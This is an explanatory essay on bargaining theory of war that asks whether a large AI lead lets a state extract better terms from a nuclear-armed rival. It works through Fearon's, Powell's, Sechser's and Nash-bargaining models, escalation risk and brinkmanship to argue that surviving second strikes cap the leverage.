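# Nuclear war costs and how much bargaining leverage AI superiority can buy

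## What does the bargaining model of war say about power and terms?

The bargaining model of war is used in political science to work out what two states would settle for when either could fight instead. One of its simplest results is that the state more likely to win a war can expect better terms without fighting. AI superiority, meaning a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI) that raises a state's military or economic power relative to a rival, would probably make a state more likely to win. It is much less clear that such a lead would bring better terms from a rival with nuclear weapons, because a war could harm both states more than losing everything in dispute would.

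The bargaining model of war tries to explain why two sides sometimes fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. War causes losses on both sides, so if both can see roughly how it would end, they could agree on that outcome now and keep whatever the war would have destroyed. Older accounts instead explained war by what the winner stood to gain, for example that Germany fought Britain and France because it wanted status and empire. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes this change in the field and says that, in the bargaining model, power affects who gets more of the settlement but not how likely war is.

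### Fearon's model

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the version that gave the theory its start. Two states, A and B, disagree over an issue whose whole value is 1. It helps to picture a territory, with x as the share that A controls. A would like x to be 1 and B would like it to be 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes the lot, and each side pays for the fighting: c_A for A and c_B for B. For states that neither like nor dislike gambling as such, war is then worth

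- to A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, which comes to p − c_A
- to B: 1 − p − c_B

A will turn down any settlement that gives it less than p − c_A, since on average it would do better by fighting. B keeps 1 − x under a settlement, so it will turn down anything that leaves it less than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as any x above p + c_B. Each of these limits is a reservation value, the worst settlement a state would accept rather than fight. Between them lies the bargaining range, all the settlements that both states prefer to war:

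p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range is c_A + c_B wide. As long as war costs both sides something, some deal beats it for both.

In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of war.

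This result needs three assumptions, and Fearon thinks none of them is demanding. The two sides can estimate p differently, but it must have one true value. Leaders must not be compulsive gamblers, though he allows that Hitler may have been one, and a dislike of risk widens the range. The issue must also be divisible, and he thinks it nearly always is once states can add money or other concessions to the deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

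On his account, wars still happen for two main reasons. Leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and good reason to lie about it, and a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's deal later. The effect of power on terms is easier to see if we set both problems aside and suppose that everyone knows p and both costs.

### What a better chance of winning buys

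Leverage is the improvement in settlement terms that a state gains from a given increase in its power. In the model that means the change in x for each change in p. Take the $100 game again and make A stronger, leaving the price of war at $20 each:

| A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 60% | $40 | $20 | $40 to $80 |
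| 70% | $50 | $10 | $50 to $90 |
| 80% | $60 | $0 | $60 to $100 |
| 90% | $70 | −$10 | $70 to $100 |

Until A's chance of winning reaches 80%, each ten-point increase raises both ends of the range by $10. The limits are p − c_A and p + c_B, and the costs do not depend on p, so each limit rises by as much as p does. If the two sides always settle at the same relative point in the range, wherever that point is, the settlement rises by the same amount and leverage equals 1.

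Fearon gets the same answer from a version of the game in which A seizes a share and B either accepts this or fights. When A knows B's costs, it seizes exactly p + c_B, so its share rises one for one with p, its probability of winning. This is the sense in which Fearon writes that a rising state will have "greater bargaining leverage" once its odds improve.

At 90%, B's limit would be $110, but there is only $100 to divide, so the top of the range stays at $100 while the bottom keeps rising. The one-for-one rule therefore holds only while both limits fall within the amount being divided. This requires c_A to be smaller than p and c_B to be smaller than 1 − p, which means the costs of war must be small relative to the prize.

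### The same war can be cheap or ruinous

In Fearon's model, the cost terms c_A and c_B measure the destruction a state expects from war relative to what it would gain by winning. He points out that if two states had little to gain from beating each other, their costs would be large even if neither expected to suffer much damage.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a war would do $20 billion of damage to B. If the war is over a province that B values at $100 billion, c_B is 0.2, as in the $100 game. If it is over a strip of border that B values at $5 billion, c_B rises to 4, and B would rather give up the strip than fight for it. If B's survival as a state is at stake, and B values that at $2 trillion, c_B falls to 0.01, and B would rather fight than surrender unless A were almost certain to win.

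So a nuclear war would have no single cost, even if everyone agreed on the number of dead. The cost varies between disputes and between the two states in a dispute, since each state weighs the damage against how much it values the prize. If A demands that B change its government, for example, B's survival is at stake over something A would merely like to have.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a related point in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview the podcast 80,000 Hours posted in March 2026. Drawing on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he argues that contests between nuclear states depend less on who has more weapons or money than on who will run the higher risk of escalation, and that this depends partly on who cares more about the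 outcome. The greatest risk of nuclear war a state will run rather than give way is usually called its resolve.

### Second strikes

A second strike is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends less on how many warheads a state owns than on how many would survive. To protect theirs, the United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks. When two rivals both have a second strike, neither can launch a large nuclear attack without near-certain devastation in return, and that prospect deters both. This is mutual assured destruction, which Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. To escape it, a state would have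 to stop its rival from retaliating. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official and Winter-Levy's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that a state could try to do this in three ways: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the command and communications networks leaders would use to order a launch, or build missile defences strong enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

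In Fearon's terms, the damage from B's second strike is part of c_A, A's cost of war. Without nuclear weapons, one would expect A's costs to fall as p, its probability of winning, rises, because a stronger army tends to win sooner and lose fewer people. But if B's nuclear force survives, B can still destroy A's cities even when it is losing on every front and p is close to 1.

Fearon also considered the case where attacking first improves a state's odds. Suppose that in the $100 game whichever side struck first had a 70% chance of winning. A and B would then each need at least $50 to refrain from attacking, so the bargaining range would shrink from $40 wide to a single point. He doubts that first-strike advantages often do this by themselves, and thinks they are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. A disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's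 nuclear forces before the rival can use them, would be an extreme first-strike advantage. Neither side has that advantage when both have secure second-strike forces.

### The ceiling claim

All this suggests a limit on what a lead in AI is worth. The ceiling claim is that nuclear war costs cap what AI superiority can extract from a nuclear state unless it threatens that state's second strike. It rests on four premises:

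1. A nuclear war would cost more than almost any stake two states could be arguing about.
2. Costs that high make threats of war incredible.
3. AI superiority raises the leader's win probability but leaves those costs alone.
4. Only a threat to the rival's second strike lowers them.

The "almost" allows for cases where a state's survival is at stake. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Pape for the view that nuclear weapons can nearly always inflict more pain than a victim can bear. That puts c_A above 1 for nearly anything that A, the state making demands, might want from B. But c_B need not be above 1 when B is fighting for its existence, and B might then sensibly prefer a terrible war to giving in. The exception therefore mostly helps the defender.

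A threat is credible if the side making it would rather carry it out than back down when the other side refuses. If A already holds a share q of the issue, its threat of war to get more is credible only if p − c_A is greater than q. Once c_A reaches 1, the threat is not credible even if A is certain to win (p = 1) and starts with nothing (q = 0). Schwartz and Horowitz likewise cite mutual assured destruction, along with the norm against using nuclear weapons, as a reason nuclear threats usually fail to convince.

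Automation may make nuclear threats more credible. In a survey experiment, researchers asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries with a nuclear strike if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more convincing, and were more inclined to back down, when an automated system was ready to carry it out. Answers to a hypothetical are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a crisis. Still, nuclear threats seem to lack credibility because someone can change their mind at the last moment, and a state might deliberately give up that freedom. It might also threaten an action that would risk war without making it certain, since a small risk of enormous losses can be worth taking.

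The premise that AI does not change the costs of war is easiest to accept in the most lopsided cases. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, imagine a country whose AI could do the work of 100 million Alan Turings against its adversaries' cyber defences. Such a country might win a conventional war against all other countries at once. They note that, according to deterrence theory, a nuclear arsenal should deter even this opponent if the arsenal can survive an attack and be used to strike back.

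The closest real comparisons are advantages in wealth and conventional arms. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand-to-one economic advantage over North Korea, but they cannot make it do much either. These cases support the premise only by analogy, since none of these advantages came from AI. The premise also simplifies, because better machines might spare A's soldiers and so lower part of c_A, but that part would be tiny next to the loss of several cities.

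The premise with "only" in it is the most demanding of the four. Shelters are a counterexample, though a small one, because they would reduce A's losses a little without affecting B's forces. Missile defence fits the premise because it works by stopping B's retaliation and so counts as a threat to the second strike. The premise concerns the costs of war, so it doesn't cover what A might gain by methods that involve no threat of war.

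Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that as long as second strikes survive, there is a limit to what even a state far ahead in AI can force on its nuclear rivals. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that by the mid-2030s a large lead could make military hardware cheap enough for one state to disarm the others, and that the prospect of this would bring that state "enormous leverage". He could accept all four premises, but he disagrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani about whether second strikes would survive a lead of that size.

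## Do very large war costs weaken the link between winning chances and terms?

The bargaining range doesn't determine which settlement the two states will reach. This hardly matters when war costs are small. If A, the AI leader, would win with probability p = 0.8 and each side's war costs would be 0.1 of the issue's value, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so A gets roughly 0.8 wherever they settle. If each side's costs would be 0.6, the range runs from 0.2 to 1. Once each side's costs reach 1, the range runs from 0 to 1 whatever p is, so a state certain to win faces the same set of possible deals as a state certain to lose.

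So when war costs as much as a nuclear war would, p can affect the settlement only through how the two states bargain. Three standard bargaining rules each give p a different effect. Unless stated otherwise, both states know p, the two costs of war and A's existing share q, and neither likes nor dislikes risk.

### An ultimatum backed by certain war

In the basic model of *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser, A makes one final demand, and war follows automatically if B refuses. Sechser adapts the model from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a pot of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In his version, B already owns the item in dispute.

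B accepts any demand up to its limit, p + c_B, so A demands exactly that. Since A can't get more than the whole issue, its share is

min(1, p + c_B)

A's own cost of war does not appear in this formula, because A never has to decide whether to fight. B's decision is therefore the same even if war would ruin A. High costs for B help A by making B more eager to avoid war. With c_B at 0.6, A gets everything once p reaches 0.4, and raising p further adds nothing. With c_B at 1, A could demand everything even if it were certain to lose the war. Very large costs therefore do weaken the link between p and terms under this rule, because A gets the whole issue while it is still fairly weak.

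A's own cost matters again when A doesn't know how much B fears war. Sechser supposes that B might be tough, with a low cost of war, or weak, with a high one. A can make a modest demand that either would accept, or a larger demand that only a weak B would accept. It should make the larger demand only if the chance that B is tough is below

(weak B's cost − tough B's cost) ÷ (A's cost + weak B's cost)

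Suppose A demands something B badly wants to keep, so that war would cost B only 0.2 times the value of the prize if B is tough and 0.5 times if it is weak. If war would cost A 0.1 times the value of the prize, A should make the larger demand whenever the chance of facing a tough B is below 50%. If war would cost A 5.5 times the value, that chance has to be below 5%. So a state that war would ruin should be cautious about how much it demands, even if it has committed itself to fight.

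B also has more reason to resist if it expects A to make further demands. A weak B that gives in reveals that it is weak, and A will demand as much as it can next time. In Sechser's two-round version, a weak B therefore refuses some demands it would have accepted if they were the last. This could be a problem for a state with a growing lead in AI, since its rival would have little reason to think that any demand was the last.

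### Splitting the gains from avoiding war

With an ultimatum, A takes the entire benefit of avoiding war. Under Nash bargaining, the two sides divide that benefit by agreeing to the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Each side's gain is what the deal gives it minus what it would get if talks failed.

If failure means war, A's gain is x − (p − c_A) and B's gain is (p + c_B) − x. These always add up to c_A + c_B, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

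x = p + (c_B − c_A)/2

A's share of the issue equals its chance of winning, p, adjusted by half the difference between the two sides' costs. If the costs are equal, they cancel out, and A gets p whether war would cost each side a tenth of the issue's value or fifty times that value. Under this rule, a lead in AI that raises p by 0.1 raises A's share by 0.1, however large the costs of war.

This result depends heavily on the costs being equal. If war would cost A 5.6 and B 5, the difference lowers A's share by 0.3. With an 80% chance of winning, A then gets 0.5, the same share it would get with even odds and equal costs. When costs are this large, a 12% difference between them can cancel out a 30-point increase in A's chance of winning.

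High costs also shrink A's advantage in willingness to risk war. Suppose p is 0.8, A holds out for 0.8, and B insists on an even split. If war would cost each side 0.3, A would accept any risk of war rather than take the even split, while B would give in once the risk passed 50%. If war would cost each side 5, A would give in once the risk passed 6%, and B once it passed about 5.7%. The formula still gives A 0.8 because A is still willing to run the greater risk, but only by about 0.3 percentage points, and governments could easily misjudge each other by more than that.

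### War as an option that either side can decline

The ultimatum and Nash's solution both treat war as the automatic result of disagreement. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) develops a model in which war happens only if one side chooses it. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. Until they agree or fight, A keeps its share q and B keeps 1 − q.

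Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the status quo. A is dissatisfied if p − c_A is greater than q, and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c_B is greater than 1 − q. They can't both be dissatisfied, because adding the two conditions would make the combined cost of war negative. If neither is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to attack, so the status quo stays. If A is dissatisfied, B offers it exactly p − c_A, which is just enough that A gains nothing by attacking, and A accepts.

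If A held out for more, B would have no reason to improve its offer, because the offer is already worth as much to A as war and A would gain nothing by fighting. Until A accepted, it would still have q, which is worse for it than the offer.

This is an example of the outside-option principle. An outside option is what a bargainer could get by leaving the negotiation. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that outside options don't affect the final deal unless a bargainer would actually leave to take one up. They criticise economists for often putting outside options into Nash's formula as if they were what each side gets when it disagrees.

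Suppose two business partners would normally split $100 evenly, but one could earn $30 elsewhere and the other has no alternative. Putting the $30 into Nash's formula gives the first partner $65. The outside-option principle gives her $50, because she wouldn't give up $50 to earn $30. If she could earn $70 elsewhere, her partner would have to pay her $70 to stay. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two methods in an experiment and report that the outside-option prediction did well against the conventional one. The experiment did not involve decisions about war, but the reasoning should apply at least as well when ending negotiations could destroy both sides.

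Powell's model assumes that there are only two states, that their agreement doesn't make either of them stronger, and that p stays fixed while they bargain. The last assumption would poorly describe a fast-moving competition in AI, but it is a reasonable starting point for asking what a lead of a given size is worth.

### Comparing the three rules

The table shows A's share under each rule when A starts with half the issue (q = 0.5) and war would cost both sides the same amount.

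| Cost to each side | A's chance of winning | Ultimatum | Nash bargaining | Optional war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When war costs 0.1, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 increases A's share by 0.2 under all three rules, so it doesn't much matter which one we use. When war costs 0.6, the ultimatum gives A everything, Nash bargaining gives it a share of p, and optional war leaves it with the half it started with.

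If war is optional, higher costs create a threshold rather than gradually reducing the value of a better chance of winning. A gets nothing new until p passes q + c_A, and after that each further increase in p raises its share by the same amount. With q at 0.5, costs of 0.3 put the threshold at 0.8. Costs of 0.6 put it at 1.1, which A can't reach because p can't exceed 1.

This also gives us a formula for the ceiling. When A is dissatisfied, it gains p − c_A − q. Since p can't be greater than 1, the most A can ever gain is

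1 − c_A − q

If this limit is zero or negative, A gains nothing, even if it is certain to win. For example, a state that holds half the issue and would lose 0.3 by fighting can gain at most 0.2. Better AI could let the state reach that limit by raising p to 1, but the state could gain more only if AI also reduced c_A.

The ceiling doesn't depend on B's cost of war. Threatening B with total destruction gains A nothing if A would rather keep what it has than fight. The ceiling does depend on how much A already holds, and it falls to zero once war would cost A as much as the part of the issue it doesn't yet have. For example, a state that already controls 90% of a territory has no credible threat of war if fighting would cost it a tenth of the territory's value. War costs can therefore prevent any change even when they are smaller than the value of the whole issue.

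The ceiling is lower still for a state that dislikes risk. Suppose A values any share at its square root, so half the issue is worth about 0.71 to it. A certain victory at a cost of 0.3 would be worth 0.7, so A would rather keep its half. In the table, where A is risk-neutral, the same victory lets it gain 0.2.

Uncertainty about war costs can raise what A gets. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A is certain to win and holds half the issue, and B's own cost is 0.6, B's best offer is to let A have 0.8 of the issue. This leaves a 20% chance that A's cost is low enough for A to attack anyway. If A's cost is actually 0.6, A accepts the offer, although it would have got nothing beyond its half if B had known its cost. B offers this much only because it thinks A's cost might be low. If B knew that A's cost was at least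 0.6, it would offer nothing extra, because A would prefer the status quo to war even at the lowest possible cost.

### Which rule fits two nuclear states?

The argument for optional war is that A can still choose whether to fight after B refuses a demand, and that if fighting would bring nuclear retaliation, A would do better to back down, whatever it said beforehand. The ultimatum model omits this choice, as does Nash bargaining when it treats war as the result of failed talks.

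Sechser defends the ultimatum as a description of some real crises, citing John F. Kennedy's demand in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba and George W. Bush's demand in 2003 that Saddam Hussein leave Iraq within 48 hours. The Iraq case doesn't help much here. Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Bush evidently preferred war to being refused, so his threat would have been credible under Powell's rule too. Kennedy did face a nuclear rival, but he would still have had to choose what to do if the Soviet Union had said no. Sechser accepts that real negotiations are much less restricted than his model, and that small changes to the rules can change the results of bargaining models a lot.

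A state might try to give up its choice about whether to attack, by automating the attack or by staking so much of its reputation on the threat that it could not bear to back down. If this worked, the ultimatum model would apply. But B could also commit itself first and make the final offer, and it would then have to give A only p − c_A, or nothing if that is negative. With costs of 0.6, A would get 0 if its chance of winning were 60%, and 0.4 if it were certain to win. The state that commits first gets most or all of the issue, but if both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight.

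It also seems unlikely that nuclear states can commit themselves this easily. If they could, and war would be worse for each side than conceding the issue, the weakest nuclear state could demand anything from the strongest by making its threat first. North Korea, for example, could dictate terms to the United States. Nuclear states do not usually give up everything to whoever issues the first ultimatum, which suggests that their threats to fight are open to doubt.

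A could still do well if B merely believed that A might fight. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) describes a simple game in which this happens. A decides whether to challenge B, and B decides whether to give in or resist. If B resists, A can fight or back down. A gets everything if B gives in and nothing if A backs down. Each state's cost of war is either low or very high, and neither knows the other's. In the outcome the paper analyses, A always challenges B, but fights only if its own costs are low. If B's costs are very high, B gives in because it can't tell whether A would fight. So A can sometimes win the whole issue by bluffing, even if it would never fight.

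Let m be the chance, in B's view, that A would fight, and let c be the cost of war to a B with very high costs. If B resists, it gets 1 when A backs down and 1 − p − c when A fights, for an average of 1 − m(p + c). Giving in is worth 0, so B gives in if m is greater than 1/(p + c). With even odds of winning, this threshold is 40% if war costs B 2 and about 5% if it costs B 20.

The more terrible the war, the less sure B has to be that A would carry out its threat, which is a real problem for the idea that nuclear threats are too incredible to work. But a much larger lead in AI would make almost no difference to whether a bluff worked, because A's chance of winning, p, barely changes how sure B has to be. With a cost of 20, raising p from 50% to 90% lowers the required chance that A would fight from 4.9% to 4.8%. For the bluff to work, B must also have some reason to think that A could expect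 to lose little in a war. If B is confident that its second strike would survive, and that A knows this, B can expect A to back down.

Instead of making a threat, A might also simply take what it wants, as in Fearon's game, leaving B to decide whether to start a ruinous war. Powell assumes that any use of force leads directly to war, so his model excludes this possibility. If A could seize something without fighting, its gains could exceed the ceiling. But A would have to be able to seize it quickly and with few losses, and a state with a lower chance of winning an all-out war might be able to do that too.

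Nash bargaining needs a different justification, since it is the only one of the three rules under which a better chance of winning keeps its full value however large the costs of war. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models, one in which bargainers want a deal because they are impatient and one in which they worry that negotiations will break down. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, provided one chooses the right disagreement point, meaning what each side is assumed to get without a deal.

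In a long dispute between two nuclear states, the main pressure to settle is probably impatience. The states can disagree for decades while each keeps what it holds, as India and Pakistan have done over Kashmir, so the status quo is the natural disagreement point and war is only an outside option. In an acute crisis, with forces on alert, war might begin without either leader deciding to start one. That makes war a more plausible disagreement point, and a better chance of winning could bring better terms. Even so, either side can normally reduce the danger by giving way. And because the costs of war are so large, small differences between the two sides' costs could easily matter more than differences in their chances of winning.

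Optional war is therefore the best of the three rules for deliberate threats between states with secure second strikes. Commitment, bluffing and surprise seizures can all let a state gain more than the ceiling allows. But when war would be ruinous, those gains depend mostly on who moves first and what the other side believes, and very little on A's chance of winning.

### What a state gains by lowering its own costs

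Each result so far has depended on a particular bargaining procedure. Fey and Ramsay ask what must be true under any procedure, including those with mediators or many rounds of offers. They use the revelation principle from economics. Whatever procedure the states use, the same outcomes can come from a simpler one in which each state reports its private information and has no reason to lie. Anything that holds for all of these simpler procedures therefore holds for every procedure.

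Suppose both states know p, but each knows only its own cost of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that in any equilibrium of any such game, a state with lower costs expects to do at least as well as it would have with higher costs, and is at least as likely to end up at war. An equilibrium is a situation where neither state could do better by changing its own strategy.

The reasoning behind the first part also shows how much lower costs are worth. Imagine that war would cost A either 0.5 or 0.4, and B can't tell which. If A's cost is 0.4, it can always act as if it were 0.5. It would then get the same settlements and run the same risk of war, but it would save 0.1 whenever war broke out. If an A with a cost of 0.5 ends up at war 10% of the time, an A with a cost of 0.4 must expect to do at least 0.01 better. An A with the higher cost could also copy an A with the lower cost, which limits how far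 apart their payoffs can be. For very small differences in cost, this gives

gain in A's payoff = reduction in A's cost × probability of war

If A secretly cut its cost of war by 0.5, and the probability of war stayed at 1%, it would gain 0.005. If there were no chance of war, it would gain nothing. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a state can benefit from greater resolve only by running a risk of war. If peace is certain, a state with low war costs must expect the same settlement as one with high war costs. Otherwise the high-cost state would imitate the low-cost one and get the better deal.

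They also find that, if each state's cost could be as low as zero, A must expect a share of exactly p in any equilibrium that is always peaceful. A state with no costs would fight rather than accept less than its chance of winning, so the settlement must give such an A at least p and such a B at least 1 − p. Because this result depends on the possibility that war costs nothing, it doesn't support Nash bargaining when war is known to be costly. If everyone knows that war would cost each side at least 0.6, the same reasoning allows any settlement from p − 0.6 to p + 0.6, within the limits of 0 and 1. If everyone knows that it would cost each side at least 1, any division is possible, whatever the value of p.

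Secret strength, like secretly low costs, doesn't get a state better terms when peace is certain. This matters because a lead in AI might be hard for others to see. In a 2009 version of the paper, Fey and Ramsay consider states that know each other's costs but are unsure how strong the other side is. If the costs of war are low enough, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong state will insist on generous terms and a weak one will pretend to be strong. If the two states' costs add up to at least 1, the value of the thing in dispute, some procedure can guarantee it. They remark that real conflicts rarely cost more than the thing in dispute is worth, but a nuclear war usually would. Peace between nuclear states could therefore survive uncertainty about who has the better AI. But in any equilibrium where peace is certain, strong and weak states must expect the same settlement,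 so A gets no better terms if it has secretly pulled ahead.

The results above assume that the other side can't observe changes in costs and strengths. If A lowers its costs in a way that B can see, B's beliefs change, and the equation above no longer gives A's gain, which again depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose A holds half the issue, has an 80% chance of winning, and visibly cuts its cost of war from 5 to 1 while B's stays at 5. Under an ultimatum nothing changes, because A was already getting everything. Under Nash bargaining, A's share rises from 0.8 to the whole issue. If war is optional, A still gets nothing new, because it would still rather keep half the issue than fight. To make its threat credible, A would have to bring its cost below p − q, which is 0.3 here. Against a nuclear rival, that would probably require destroying or blocking nearly all of the rival's weapons before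 they could reach A's cities.

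## What if a war only might turn nuclear?

If any war would be nuclear, the state ahead in AI (A) can gain very little by threatening one. But A could threaten a conventional war instead. That war might lead to a nuclear exchange, or one side might win without one. The escalation risk, r, is the probability of a nuclear exchange. If r is small, the average cost of the war could be small too, even though its worst outcome would be ruinous.

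### The highest risk A can credibly threaten

Suppose a nuclear exchange would cost each side N and leave no prize for anyone to win. If the war stays conventional, A wins the whole issue with probability p, and the fighting costs each side k. To A, war is then worth

(1 − r)(p − k) − rN

A's threat is credible if this is more than q, the share A already holds. Rearranging gives the highest escalation risk at which the threat stays credible:

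r* = (p − k − q)/(p − k + N)

The top of the fraction is what A would gain by fighting a conventional war instead of keeping its share. The bottom is how much worse off A would be if that war turned nuclear.

Suppose A holds half the issue (q = 0.5), k is 0.1 and N is 10, so a nuclear exchange would cost ten times what the whole issue is worth. Then r* is 1.9% if A has an 80% chance of winning and 3.7% if A is certain to win. So even if A is certain to win a conventional war, its threat isn't credible when the war has a one-in-25 chance of turning nuclear. With N at 100, the two values of r* fall to 0.2% and 0.4%.

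Below r*, however, p matters almost as much as it would without nuclear weapons. If r is 1% and N is 10, war is worth 0.59 to A at p = 0.8 and 0.79 at p = 1. If either side can decline to fight, B has to offer A that much to keep the peace, so an extra 0.2 in p gets A almost 0.2 more of the issue. The ceiling claim's second premise, that the costs of nuclear war make threats of war not credible, therefore applies to a conventional war only if that war is likely enough to turn nuclear. Nuclear states have fought each other so rarely that nobody can say with much confidence whether r would be nearer 0.1% or 10%.

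Under Nash bargaining, where the two sides split the gains from avoiding war, r has a different effect. A's share is half the issue plus half the difference between what war is worth to A and what it is worth to B. Equal costs cancel out, as before, leaving

x = 0.5 + (1 − r)(p − 0.5)

With p at 0.8, A gets 0.8 if there is no escalation risk, 0.77 if r is 10%, and 0.65 if r is 50%. These shares are the same whether N is 10 or 1,000. The terms depend less on p as r rises because a better army is worth nothing in a war with no winner. Unequal nuclear costs also affect the terms, but only in proportion to r. If r is 10% and a nuclear exchange would cost A 12 and B 10, A's share falls by 0.1.

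### Brinkmanship

These calculations treat r as given, but states can also raise it on purpose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, sets out the puzzle that led Thomas Schelling to this idea, which is that two nuclear arsenals might be expected to cancel out if neither side can credibly threaten an all-out nuclear attack. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". In this strategy, known as brinkmanship, a state begins a crisis or a limited war that might get out of control even if nobody decides to start a nuclear war. It can then hold on, or raise the danger further, and hope that the other side gives way first. Russia has tried something like this to keep the United States and NATO from giving Ukraine more support, though *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes the attempt as only a weak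 approximation of Schelling's strategy.

How far each state will go depends on its resolve, for which Powell gives a formula. Let w be what a state gets if it prevails, −s what it gets if it submits, and −d what it gets if events go out of control. Its resolve R is the risk at which holding on and submitting are equally good:

R = (w + s)/(w + d)

This has the same form as r*, and equals it if prevailing means fighting a conventional war worth p − k and submitting means keeping q. But in this version of brinkmanship, a state prevails because the other side backs down, so the chance of winning a war doesn't matter.

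Suppose A holds half the issue and demands the rest, with N at 10. If B backs down, A gains 0.5, so A's resolve is 0.5/11, or 4.5%. B is defending its own half, and its resolve is 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. If B cares twice as much about the issue, so that the harm it suffers from a nuclear exchange is only five times the issue's value, its resolve rises to 9.1%. B then keeps its half because it will run more risk than A, no matter how good A's army is.

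Powell finds that no crisis occurs if both states know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute state knows it would eventually have to back down, so it does better to give way before there is any danger. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one.

Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks. The side willing to run more risk wins, but both sides have to run the risk at which the loser drops out. This makes states bid cautiously. In one of his examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve, meaning the largest risk it would accept for guaranteed success, is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding on a little longer makes the other side only somewhat likelier to quit. A state also does better if its rival believes it is resolute, since the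 rival then quits sooner.

A state with poor technology can also use brinkmanship. According to *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, a potential aggressor gains a great deal of bargaining power if it can take a visible step that might lead to war, even when war would harm both sides. Brinkmanship therefore lets a state get more than the ceiling on deliberate threats of war, but it gives the leader in AI no special advantage in doing so.

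It also depends on leaders believing that events could escape their control. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis did believe this, and that they used the risk to limit what the Soviet Union could do. But Trachtenberg doubts whether wars start this way. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* recounts his argument that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of the July Crisis of 1914. If leaders came to agree with him, they would think r was close to zero unless somebody chose to use nuclear weapons. A state with a large conventional advantage would then find it easier to threaten war.

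### When more force brings more risk

Powell initially simplified brinkmanship by leaving out military strength, but he later included it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he notes that standard accounts ignore the military balance largely by assumption, although leaders in some crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. Using more force makes a state more likely to prevail if events stay under control, but also makes events more likely to get out of control.

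In the r* model, with N at 10 and p around 0.8, raising p by ten percentage points is worth at most about 0.9 points of extra escalation risk. With N at 100, it is worth only about 0.1 points. So if sending another army corps would raise A's chance of winning from 75% to 85% but also raise the risk of a nuclear exchange by 2 points, A would do better not to send it.

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, a lecture on the same trade-off, Powell (2012) describes what happens when the challenger knows how its resolve compares with the defender's. If the challenger is more resolute, it adds force until the gain from a better chance of success no longer outweighs the extra risk. If the defender is more resolute, the challenger has to hold back. Suppose the challenger, A, would run a risk of up to 3% and the defender, B, up to 5%, and a full-scale offensive would allow the risk to climb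 as high as 4%. B could let it climb that far, and A would have to quit first. So A uses a smaller force that keeps the risk from passing 3%, and accepts a lower chance of winning.

When neither side is sure who is more resolute, the challenger may use a great deal of force and both may run a high risk of disaster. Even then, according to the main result of the 2015 paper, a challenger uses less military power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. A state defending something close to home usually cares more about it than a distant rival does. The defender's likely resolve therefore limits how much of its military lead A can use, separately from the cost of nuclear war itself. For example, A might have a 95% chance of winning with everything it has, but only a 70% chance with the force it dares to send.

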